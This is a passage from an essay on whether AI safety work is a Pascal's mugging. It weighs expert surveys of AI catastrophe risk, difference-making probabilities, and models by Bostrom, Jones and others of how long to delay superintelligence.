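| Expected number of lives | Fund the project | Fund the project | Fund the project |
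| Bounded utility | Fund the project | Fund the project | Save one person |
| Probability discounting | Fund the project | Depends on the threshold | Save one person |
| Stochastic dominance | Fund the project | Fund the project | Either |
| Schwitzgebel's proposal | Fund the project | Probably fund the project | Use judgement |

At a probability of 1 in 100, every rule favours the project, even if the donor counts only the people now alive and ignores the 10<sup>52</sup> future lives. The same holds at 1 in a million unless she adopts a threshold like Buffon's or sets *K* below about a million. With *K* that low, she would also rather save a million people for certain than take a 49% chance of saving everyone alive.

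At a probability of 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>, the project would save an expected 8 × 10<sup>−21</sup> of the people now alive, so the case for it depends entirely on the vast future. With these settings, none of the four rules requires the donor to fund it, but they disagree about whether she may. Under bounded utility or Monton's version of discounting, funding it would be a mistake, while Smith's version and Tarsney's rule permit her either to fund it or to decline.

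These last verdicts also depend on the chosen ceiling or amount of uncertainty. With *K* at 10<sup>40</sup>, bounded utility favours the project even at a probability of 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>, and so does dominance if the range of uncertainty is that wide. Someone who adopts one of these rules to avoid fanaticism must therefore defend both the rule and a particular ceiling or amount of uncertainty.

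## Whether preparing for AI rests on tiny probabilities

A rule that limits the influence of tiny probabilities may or may not favour work on AI, depending on how likely that work is to help. Critics often call AI safety a Pascal's mugging, which suggests that this probability is minuscule. Defenders usually answer that the risk from AI isn't small.

### High stakes and low probabilities

Yudkowsky gave an early version of this answer in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009). He had remarked that if humanity could have an infinite future, losing it would outweigh every finite mistake, and someone asked whether this was a form of Pascal's wager. Yudkowsky replies that the wager fails because its probability is tiny and rival gods are possible, not because the reward is large. He complains that when people hear of a huge payoff, they notice that the argument would work even if the probability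 were tiny, and then assume that it is tiny.

It is a mistake to judge how likely an outcome is by how much is at stake. A patient who learns that an operation could kill her doesn't yet know how often it does. Yudkowsky's examples were cryonics (freezing dead people in the hope that future medicine can revive them) and the possibility that physics allows unlimited computation. He thought both had a substantial probability, whatever their payoffs. Anyone who gives the same answer about AI needs evidence that the risk is substantial, and people usually cite surveys of experts.

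### What experts estimate

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its 2023 survey asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", as Kauk (2026) records in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. The question gives no time limit. It also covers more than extinction, so someone who answers 10% could have in mind a future in which humanity survives under the permanent control of machines.

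AI Impacts published its latest survey results in September 2026, using answers researchers gave in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published at six leading academic venues. About one in ten replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. The organisers think the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less at these venues than they used to.

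The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, puts more precise questions to a panel of experts. Its latest estimates, from May and June 2026, appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. They concern a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median expert gave these probabilities:

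| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

"Slow" means AI is merely a capable assistant, and "rapid" means it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work. Such a catastrophe could leave most of humanity alive, so extinction should be less likely than the catastrophe itself.

Some higher figures concern much smaller disasters. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business continued as usual. But a financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic.

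The answers also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% when a Harvard audience answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question, but these people had chosen to attend an event on the subject. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, also puts the risk of extinction at about 50%, with no stated deadline.

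Estimates of the risk vary widely, but nearly all of them would have to be many orders of magnitude too high for the risk to be as improbable as the mugger's magic powers in Pascal's mugging.

### Baseline risk and the chance of making a difference

In April 2026 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that this doesn't answer the charge. The surveys are about how likely a catastrophe is. Someone deciding whether to work on AI safety needs the difference-making probability, the probability that her action changes whether the catastrophe happens. That probability can be tiny even if the baseline risk, the probability of catastrophe if nothing more is done, is high.

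Thornley imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time, sending everyone to heaven if it lands heads and everyone to hell if tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make the coin land heads in return for your wallet. When you object that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, he replies that it can't be, because the probability of everyone going to hell is 50%.

His reply is true and should persuade nobody, since your wallet makes a difference only if he can control God's coin. Thornley leaves the numbers vague, but suppose you give the stranger a 1 in 10<sup>20</sup> chance of telling the truth, and the coin will decide the fate of 10<sup>21</sup> people. Half the time it would have landed heads anyway, so paying saves an expected

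½ × 10<sup>−20</sup> × 10<sup>21</sup> = 5 people

An expected-value maximiser has to pay, just as in Bostrom's version, although the baseline risk is one in two.

Baseline risk still matters because it limits how much risk anyone can remove. If AI had a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing a catastrophe, no research programme could lower the probability by more than that. A high baseline risk leaves room for a large reduction, but it does not show that anyone can achieve one.

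Thornley doesn't think that AI safety is a Pascal's mugging either. He believes an individual's chance of averting catastrophe is high enough, partly because most of his readers are only a few introductions away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. Those connections suggest that a person could reach people in power, but he doesn't estimate how often doing so would change the outcome. In another discussion, a critic guessed that a typical person working on AI safety lowers the risk by about 50 in a million or less, and considered it Pascalian to devote a career to such a chance. Someone replied that people would happily enter a lottery with a 1 in 20,000 chance of winning if the prize were large enough relative to the ticket price.

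One reply to Thornley was that the argument is often about what a government should do. A critic may grant that the United States could greatly reduce the risk if it tried, and still call the effort a mugging because he thinks the risk itself is remote. Evidence of a high baseline risk is an answer to that critic. Thornley accepted this, but said he had mostly heard the argument from people reassuring individuals about their own careers. An individual can't assume that she could greatly reduce the risk.

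### Ten thousand people and one percentage point

Another reply was that many small contributions can add up to a large change. Suppose that 10,000 people work on AI safety and together cut the risk of a catastrophe by one percentage point. On average, each of them lowers it by

0.01 ÷ 10,000 = 0.000001

or one in a million. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive, each contributor saves an expected 8,000 of them, and together they save an expected 80 million.

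If all 10,000 people stayed at home because one in a million is too small to bother with, they would lose the whole percentage point. *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either* raises this as an objection to ignoring probabilities below a threshold, since under such a rule one person could have to reject a project that a group of 100 should go ahead with. Under Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, each of the 10,000 people should give up, although as a group they should carry on.

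Someone choosing a career needs to know how much one more person would reduce the risk, which can differ from the average reduction per person. It is usually lower than the average if others have already done the most useful work. For example, if the total reduction grows with the square root of the number of people, and the first person lowers the risk by 1 in 10,000, the ten-thousandth lowers it by only about 1 in 2 million.

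The contributions must also add up. If the stranger in the alley is lying, giving him a million wallets does no more good than giving him one, and if all 10,000 researchers rely on an approach that can't work, they will all fail. The comparison with a group therefore helps only someone who has reason to think the group can succeed.

Yudkowsky had drawn a similar distinction in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (2013). He refuses to multiply tiny probabilities by huge stakes when judging a whole project, but accepts that each extra dollar given to a promising project will raise its chance of success only very slightly. He calls a project a Pascal's wager only if its whole route to a good outcome has a tiny probability. This conflicts with a literal reading of Thornley's test. If $10 billion would cut the risk by one percentage point, each dollar cuts it by an average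 of one in a trillion, so giving a dollar might count as a mugging while giving the whole sum would not. Yudkowsky's version avoids this because it judges the whole project rather than each dollar.

### Voting and flying

People often act on chances of about one in a million, and nobody calls it Pascal's mugging. In an election with ten million voters, the chance that one vote decides the result might be one in a million if the race is close. Suppose that a win for the better party would make each of ten million people $100 richer. By voting, a person gains an expected hundredth of a cent for herself, but an expected $1,000 for everyone together, which is a good return on an hour of her time.

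*If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging* compares work on catastrophic risks with campaign volunteering, which takes far more time than voting. It puts a volunteer's chance of swinging a US presidential election between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. Its guess for a talented person who devoted her life to preventing a global catastrophe is one or two orders of magnitude lower, between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 1 billion. The essay finds no point between the two cases at which expected value should stop applying.

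Critics reply that voting does some good even when it doesn't decide the result, because it helps keep democracy going and a party that wins by less than it expected may change its policies. A researcher whose work doesn't affect the outcome may achieve less over her career, although she might still make AI products more reliable.

Airline safety involves similar probabilities. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, and an engine failure causes a fatal crash on far fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still practise for engine failures in simulators, and before each take-off they plan what to do if an engine stops. A pilot who skipped the plan would almost certainly land safely, but passengers would not accept "Pascal's mugging" as a reason for skipping it.

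These examples show that a one-in-a-million chance can be worth acting on, but not that an AI catastrophe is that likely. The figures for elections and aircraft are also much easier to check. Past results show how often elections are close, and airlines make millions of flights a year, so engineers can count the failures. An AI catastrophe might happen only once, so there may be no earlier cases to count.

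### The mugger in the pub

The mugger in *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again*, by the philosopher Dylan Balfour, takes advantage of this lack of evidence. He tells Pascal's descendant that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will wipe out humanity. The brewery that makes Pascal's beer also develops vaccines, he claims, and needs another £2 for its electricity bill to finish one in time. Pascal gives the plague a one-in-a-billion chance, and the story about the brewery a further one in a million. The mugger then shows him research on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, which estimates that ten quadrillion people could still live on Earth. The expected number of lives saved by buying the pint is

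10<sup>−9</sup> × 10<sup>−6</sup> × 10<sup>16</sup> = 10

Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out later anyway. That still leaves a tenth of a life in expectation, so he buys the pint.

The mugger can do this only because Pascal accepts several premises. He maximises expected utility, adds up happiness across people with no upper limit, is not averse to risk, and counts everybody equally, however far in the future they live. The next table shows what happens to the original ten lives if he gives up one premise at a time. Saving one person for certain counts as 1.

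| Pascal's view | Value of the pint |
|---|---|
| All the premises | 10 |
| Only the eight billion people now alive count | 0.000008 |
| Future lives count for 1% less each year | 0.000001 |
| Utility has a ceiling, with *K* = ten billion | 0.00001 |
| Utility is the square root of the number of lives saved | 0.0000001 |

For comparison, £2 given to a charity that saves a life for every $5,000 would save about 0.0005 lives in expectation. The pint is a better use of the money only if Pascal keeps all his premises. He could also avoid that conclusion by ignoring probabilities below a high enough threshold, but Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion is too low.

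If each of the 10,000 people lowers the risk by one in a million, the case for their work doesn't depend on any of the premises that the table removes, because the benefit to people now alive is enough to justify it. But the one-in-a-million figure has to be roughly right, and a sceptic may suspect that someone made up the combined one percentage point, much as Pascal made up his probabilities at the bar.

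### Whether the estimates are any good

Many people who call AI safety Pascalian suspect that the probabilities behind it are unsupported. They aren't claiming that the probability is small, and they wouldn't necessarily object to acting on a small one. If well-tested models of asteroid orbits gave a new telescope a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction, it would be reasonable to multiply that figure by the stakes. An unsupported figure of 1% deserves less trust, because it might be wrong by any factor.

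Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect society to adopt AI slowly, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that the published probabilities are guesses. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, but human extinction caused by AI resembles nothing that has happened before. They argue that there is also no theory from which to calculate its probability. Scientists can estimate how often large asteroids hit because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. The risk from AI depends on technical progress and on how people govern AI, and nobody knows how to model these in the same way.

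The guesses also vary widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long forecasting tournament. The median AI expert put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting other events, put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. Participants could earn money by persuading one another, but few changed their minds.

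It is practically impossible to tell from forecasters' past predictions which of them greatly overestimate rare dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never reports less than 1%, so she calls a one-in-a-million risk 1%. They calculate that, under a common scoring rule that penalises confident mistakes, it would take about a hundred million predictions to show that she was worse than a forecaster without this habit.

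The problem is less severe for higher estimates. By the same calculation, it would take only about ten thousand predictions to expose a forecaster who never gave a probability below 10%, the median estimate in the latest AI Impacts survey. But skill at predicting elections or wars might not carry over to AI.

Surveying more people doesn't help if they share a bias. People may go into AI research because they already believe AI will change the world, and published estimates can influence later ones. Agreement can therefore arise without independent evidence. When Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, the middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas the researchers' had run from 0% to 70% in 2023. He thinks the models were probably repeating what people had written, including the results of earlier surveys.

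A lack of precedent can also make estimates too low. In the late 1930s the physicist Leo Szilard worried that uranium might sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Fermi, who later built the first reactor, dismissed this as a "remote possibility", by which he meant 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if we may die of it. Yudkowsky argues that Fermi's figure was far too low because the known physics implied a chain reaction, although nobody had produced one. But Szilard had a physical theory to reason from, and Narayanan and Kapoor say there is no comparable theory for AI.

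The surveys may not even measure baseline risk, meaning the risk if nobody acts. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives the example of an asteroid that people would certainly deflect. The probability that it destroys us is close to zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the deflection for that reason. For an asteroid, one can estimate the baseline risk instead. That is harder for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful, so it is hard to say what "nobody acts" would mean. A researcher who answers 10% may be assuming a great deal of safety work or hardly any, and we can't tell from her answer how much good additional work would do.

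### Deciding without a reliable estimate

Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with government, which they think should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They warn that even a 1% risk to billions of lives could seem to justify stopping AI development, and they think drastic measures need better evidence. They want governments to choose policies that do good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development because they think restrictions would probably increase the risk.

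Another commenter objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or that they would make things worse. Governments should also check that their policies would do more good than harm if the risk turned out to be high.

A decision to do nothing also relies on an estimate of probability. Suppose that a restriction on AI would cost $1 trillion, and a government values each of eight billion lives at $1 million. Preventing a catastrophe that would kill everyone is then worth $8,000 trillion, so by expected value the restriction is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of that catastrophe by more than 1 in 8,000. A government that refuses because of the cost is acting as though the reduction would be smaller than that. It may be right, but it has to justify its estimate, as do those who favor the restriction.

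The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argues that doubt about the estimates doesn't make the stakes low. He says that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high, even if a model that deserves 99% confidence implies that they are low. *Epistemics (Part 10)* quotes this passage and criticises it as the "nontrivial probability gambit". If someone gives a 1% weight to a model in which AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and is otherwise sure that it won't, her overall probability is 0.1%. But she has to justify the 1%, and the 0.1% is a baseline risk, whereas the government in the example needs to know how far its restriction would lower that risk.

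Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the two sides don't need equally good reasons, because those who want to restrict freedom should bear the burden of proof. This principle concerns when coercion is legitimate, and a government can accept it without thinking the risk is low. It doesn't settle what developers owe to people who never agreed to the dangers their systems might create. It is also a much weaker objection to measures that coerce nobody. On the same figures, a $1 billion research programme would be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by more than 1 in 8 million.

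## When both the gains and the losses could be vast

A government that weighs the cost of restricting AI against the lives that restrictions might save leaves out the enormous good AI might also do. Yudkowsky originally claimed that success could be arbitrarily good and failure arbitrarily bad. Considering only failure supports caution, but considering only success supports building AI as fast as possible just as strongly.

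### The many-gods objection

Pascal's wager on an infinite reward in heaven has the same weakness. The philosopher Denis Diderot replied that an imam could make the same argument. Any religion that promises heaven to its followers and hell to everyone else can offer this wager, and nobody can accept all of them. Some defenders of the wager reply that only infinite rewards matter, which rules out gods who offer a finite reward. That leaves fewer gods to consider, but if at least two remain, one still has to ask which is more likely to exist.

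A 2026 article in Persuasion raises a similar objection to the argument for banning superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). It suggests replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" in that argument, and claims the result is much more plausible. AI could help someone design a deadly virus, but it could also help design a vaccine, perhaps one that works against all such viruses. It might also protect us from asteroids, climate change or mass starvation, and a ban could deprive us of that protection.

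The swap is a good answer to anyone who argues for caution only because AI's effects could be vast. It gives much less support to the claim that AI is more likely to save us than to destroy us. Releasing a virus takes far fewer steps than vaccinating everyone against it. The article also denies that self-improvement can accelerate indefinitely. If that is right, the benefits and harms may both be finite, and their probabilities matter.

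### Two unlimited outcomes

Suppose that building AI now has a 60% chance of a vast gain and a 40% chance of a vast harm. Waiting ten years would cut the chance of harm to 10%. It would also cut the chance of the gain to 50%, because there is a 40% chance that something would stop us from ever building AI, an outcome that scores zero. The expected values are:

| Size of the gain | Size of the harm | Build now | Wait |
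|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 million | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| 10 million | 1 million | 5.6 million | 4.9 million |
| Infinite | Infinite | Undefined | Undefined |

In the last row, the expected value of each option is the sum of a positive and a negative infinity, which is undefined. The same problem arises with vast but finite outcomes if their probabilities fall too slowly as the outcomes grow, as in de Blanc's theorem.

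With finite stakes, waiting is better unless the gain is more than three times as large as the harm, because it lowers the chance of the harm by 30 percentage points and the chance of the gain by 10. If neither has a limit, we still need to know the ratio between them, and the gain might always be ten times as large as the harm. Someone who feels that unlimited stakes obviously favour caution may be imagining that the two grow together, as in the first row.

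### What delay costs if the whole future counts

Bostrom estimated the cost of delay in *Astronomical Waste*, which first appeared in 2003. He considered the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and assumed that it contains about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. If a civilisation used each star to power computers performing 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second, and simulating a human brain took 10<sup>17</sup>, the number of minds it could run at once would be

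10<sup>13</sup> × 10<sup>42</sup> ÷ 10<sup>17</sup> = 10<sup>38</sup>

Each century of delay would then lose about 10<sup>38</sup> lives, or roughly 10<sup>29</sup> a second. Even if only biological humans count, with ten billion around each star, each second of delay would lose more than ten trillion lives.

This looks like an overwhelming argument for speed, but *Astronomical Waste* draws the opposite lesson, that a utilitarian should care about safety far more than pace. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could cause would probably last for years or decades. If the good future would last a billion years, reducing the risk of losing it by one percentage point is worth

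0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10,000,000 years of delay

A ten-year delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one in 100 million. The number of lives per second doesn't affect this threshold, because it multiplies both the loss from delay and the loss from extinction.

How much delay safety is worth depends on the expected length of the future. In Thorstad's model with a constant 20% risk of extinction per century, surviving this century gives humanity only about five more centuries in expectation. If AI doesn't change that risk, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth about five years of delay.

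Other dangers continue while we wait. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares them with the risk from AI, assuming that a successful launch would end them. Waiting then makes sense only while another year of safety work removes more risk from AI than the other dangers add. Suppose that nuclear war, engineered diseases and other such dangers together have a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year. If another year of work would reduce the risk from AI only from 3% to 2.95%, it is better to go ahead. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. *Astronomical Waste* is still right that safety matters more than speed, but launching sooner may sometimes be safer than waiting.

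According to *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, the belief that AI needs a different kind of analysis from housing policy, medicine or even war comes from Bostrom's essay. That belief depends on how much value human extinction would destroy. If AIs replaced humanity and led good lives, a utilitarian who counted those lives might think that much of the future's value had survived. She would then have less reason to delay AI to prevent human extinction, but she would still have to worry about a future with no happy minds.

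### Counting only people now alive

*Astronomical Waste* also considers people who care mainly about those who already exist. They have a reason to hurry, because a civilisation that spreads through the galaxies in a thousand years will not help anyone who dies in 2060. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out how much they should hurry. He compares superintelligence to dangerous surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, since about 170,000 people already die every day.

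In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. A successful superintelligence would develop medicine that keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If success raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the cutoff would be 33%.

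The model assumes the worst outcome is death, which scores zero. If failure instead meant 1,400 years of misery, as bad as the 1,400 years gained from success would be good, the cutoff would fall from 97% to 49%. The calculation therefore doesn't cover the most extreme harms Yudkowsky's argument allows.

A choice between now and never also leaves out the possibility of making AI safer first. Let *m*<sub>0</sub> be the yearly death rate before superintelligence, *m*<sub>1</sub> the rate afterwards, *p*<sub>0</sub> the risk of launching now, and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. The best time to wait is

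*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*<sub>0</sub>(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)]

or no time at all if this is negative. Some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* are:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | 5% risk now | 20% risk now | 50% risk now | 80% risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch | Launch | Launch | Launch |
| 1% | Launch | Launch | Launch | 14 years |
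| 10% | Launch | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If a launch has a 20% risk of failure that falls by a tenth each year, waiting one year raises the chance of success by two percentage points. But a person with a 2.5% chance of dying that year could miss an 80% chance of a very long life, which is also a loss of two points. Waiting and launching are almost equally good, so the best delay is short. The best delay is longest when the risk falls at a moderate rate, because very slow progress gives little reason to wait and very fast progress soon removes most of the risk.

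Bostrom then varies the assumptions. If the risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best delay is zero. It rises to 29 years if people value each later year 3% less than the one before. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, the best delay returns to zero. Adding a mild aversion to risk raises it to 4.4 years.

Even a long wait can end in a dangerous launch. In the version with all three adjustments, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, people should wait 8.4 years and then launch with a 21% chance that everyone dies.

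Most of these results depend on the extra years of a long life keeping their value. In the simplest model, someone who thinks living 1,400 years is only twice as good as living 40 should refuse any risk above 50%. Bostrom accepts that the best delay would be significantly longer if there were little value in living much beyond 70. He rejects that view because illness and loneliness may be why people tire of life at 80, and he expects superintelligence to remedy both.

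The larger omission is future generations, which Bostrom deliberately leaves for later work. Eight billion people living for 1,400 years would live about 11 trillion years in total. If ten quadrillion people could still live on Earth for 70 years each, their total would be about 60,000 times as large. Someone who gives future people even 1% of the weight of present people would therefore reach conclusions much closer to those of *Astronomical Waste*.

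In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom adds that the model leaves out much of what living people want. Many care about future generations, and he expects most would think it crazy to accept even a small risk of extinction for the chance to live to 1,000. He also objects that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

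Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. But consent is a problem even if his numbers are right. A patient may choose dangerous surgery for herself, whereas a company that launches superintelligence makes the choice for everyone, including a healthy child who could safely wait several decades.

### How much risk economic growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how long society should run AI. In his first model, the benefit is higher consumption rather than longer life. Consumption grows by 10% a year while AI is running, but each year also brings a risk δ of human extinction. When society switches AI off, consumption stays at the level it has reached.

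Americans consume about $40,000 a year on average, and economists value a year of life at about $250,000, or roughly six years' consumption. Let *v* be this ratio. Running AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

δ × *v* ≤ 10%

The left side is the expected loss of life, and the right side is the gain in consumption. At an extinction risk of 1% a year, the loss starts at 6%, so society should switch AI on. As people get richer, their lives become more valuable to them, and society should switch AI off when *v* reaches 10.

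How soon that happens depends on the utility function. Let *c* be consumption as a multiple of today's. If utility is logarithmic, *v* = 6 + ln *c*, and *v* reaches 10 only when people are 55 times as rich. That takes 40 years, with a total extinction risk of about one in three. If utility is 7 − 1/*c*, utility never exceeds 7, and *v* = 7*c* − 1. Then *v* reaches 10 when people are 57% richer, which takes 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4%.

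At a risk of 2% a year, the loss starts at 12%, and society should never switch AI on under either function. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration, so the drop from 40 years to none shows how little one can conclude without a good estimate of the risk.

In his second model, people face a single risk of extinction, at the moment they adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table gives the largest risk worth taking. γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. It is 1 for logarithmic utility and 2 for the bounded function above.

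| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and 200-year lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

With exactly logarithmic utility, infinite consumption is infinitely good, so it justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing and points out that economists often use functions with γ above 1. With γ at 2, even infinite consumption raises utility only from today's 6 to 7, and people have too much to lose to take a large risk for that gain.

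Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than higher consumption does, because extra consumption is worth less as people get richer. They also reverse the effect of caring more about the future. If γ is 2 and consumption becomes infinite, counting later years more heavily lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also doubles life expectancy, the same change raises it from 30% to 91%. Births stay constant in the model while deaths fall, so the population grows much faster if AI succeeds. Jones also gives an example without this growth, in which doubling everyone's lifespan is worth a 50% risk of extinction.

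These results seem to contradict *Astronomical Waste*, which favours safety for the sake of the same vast future. They differ because Jones compares adopting AI now with never adopting it, so refusing it gives up the benefits permanently. He notes that waiting may be best if safety work can reduce the risk.

### Extinction is permanent

Even if the possible gain and harm from AI are equally large, people have a reason for caution, because they can still build AI after a mistaken delay but cannot undo extinction. Jones cites work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who show that it can be best to delay a transformative technology when some of its harms are irreversible.

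Delay also does some irreversible harm. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people die in ten years, and a later superintelligence might not be able to bring any of them back. For someone who counts only people now alive, preventing these deaths is a large part of the good AI could do. If all future generations count, it is a much smaller part, though the deaths are still a terrible loss.

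A temporary delay could also become permanent. Bostrom compares society to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait a little longer. Healthy, comfortable people may always prefer to put off a dangerous launch, and by the time they are old, younger people will be making the decision.

A delay meant to be permanent is seldom as final as extinction. A later generation can repeal a ban if it learns how to build AI safely, and in the meantime people can still have good lives. The difference is smaller if another catastrophe is likely before anyone repeals the ban, or if enforcing it creates a dictatorship that lasts for centuries. Irreversibility therefore favours delay only if the delay is more likely to prevent a permanent loss than to cause one.

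### Waiting to learn

We may also learn which outcome to expect by waiting. In Bostrom's 2026 paper, developers test a finished system, which fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk. They can then decide when to launch based on the results instead of fixing a date in advance. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average delay from 1.5 to 3.0 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the average delay from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because developers launch sooner when the results are good. Testing improves the expected outcome in both scenarios.

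Information is useful only if people can do something better with it. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of giving everyone 1,400 more years and a 50% chance of killing everyone. Launching it now gives each person an expected 700 years. Suppose people could instead wait five years and learn for certain whether it is safe. If all they could do with an unsafe system was abandon it, they could expect only about 640 years, because some would die during the wait and the rest would have only 40 years left if the system was unsafe. If they had a 50% chance of repairing an unsafe system by then, they could expect about 940 years.

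For people who count the whole future, even the first kind of waiting is worthwhile. Five years is a tiny part of that future, and humanity can try again after abandoning an unsafe system.

How much people learn from a pause depends on when it happens. Researchers can't fully test a system that doesn't exist yet, so Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest just after developers have built a superintelligence and before they release it widely. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build the system quickly and then take time before releasing it widely. In one of his scenarios, work on the finished system reduces the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for another year, and more slowly after that. If the risk is 20% when the system is ready, the best pause in this scenario is 1.3 years.

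An earlier pause might even remove society's chance to learn from weaker systems. If companies stop training AI while chips and algorithms keep improving, progress may be very abrupt when they start again. Racing ahead in order to pause later is also risky, because a developer with competitors close behind may be unable to stop. Bostrom estimates that the leading company is only a few months ahead, which is less than the 1.3-year pause that is optimal in his model.

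### Preparing for a good outcome

One can also accept the swap of "save" for "destroy" and reply that saving humanity requires more than destroying it does. An AI needs great power to do either vast good or vast harm, but to do vast good it must also have suitable goals, understand what people value, and keep those goals as it changes. If a good outcome depends on ten independent things going right, each with a 90% chance, the chance that all of them go right is about 35%. If preparation raises each chance to 99%, the overall chance rises to about 90%.

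On this view, the hope of a vast gain is a reason to be careful. Yudkowsky's argument was about building friendly AI, and someone who thinks its benefits have no limit should want to get the design right. The many-gods objection is that whatever pleases one god may anger another. It has less force here, because the same preparation makes the good outcome more likely and the bad one less likely.

A sceptic can question whether success requires so much. Companies already try to make AI follow instructions because customers want useful products, so some of the ten conditions may be met without special effort. Failing to meet one might also lead only to a mediocre future.

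Preparation doesn't always require delay. A laboratory can hire more safety researchers while it continues to develop AI, and so avoid losing its lead to a less careful competitor. But if a system takes three years to make safe and only one to build, it will be finished before it is safe unless the added researchers can shorten the safety work to one year. Whether prudence requires slowing down depends on how long the safety work takes and whether other developers would slow down too.

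## Precautionary principles and what they require

Estimates of the danger from AI differ by factors of ten or more, so some people would rather follow a precautionary principle than rely on calculations.

Every precautionary principle has three parts: the harm it covers, the evidence that triggers it and the action it requires. A rule about forest fires might cover any fire that could reach houses, apply after ten days without rain, and ban campfires. Changing any one part makes a different rule. If the ban applied only after somebody saw smoke, it would protect far fewer houses.

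The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, contains a weak version of the precautionary principle. It says that scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The United Nations' earlier World Charter for Nature contains a strong version, under which an activity should not go ahead if people don't fully understand the harm it might do.

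Under the weak version, an AI company can't justify refusing to pay for safety research by saying that nobody has proved its systems dangerous. It can still claim that the research costs more than it is worth, and checking that claim again requires estimating probabilities. The strong version avoids these estimates by requiring the developer to show that the system is safe. But nobody can fully understand a system before it exists, so a literal reading would forbid building any new system.

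### Gardiner's conditions for maximin

One way to make precaution exact is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Maximin is a poor general rule. The economist John Harsanyi pointed out that someone who followed it would turn down a good job in another city for a bad one at home, because the plane there might crash.

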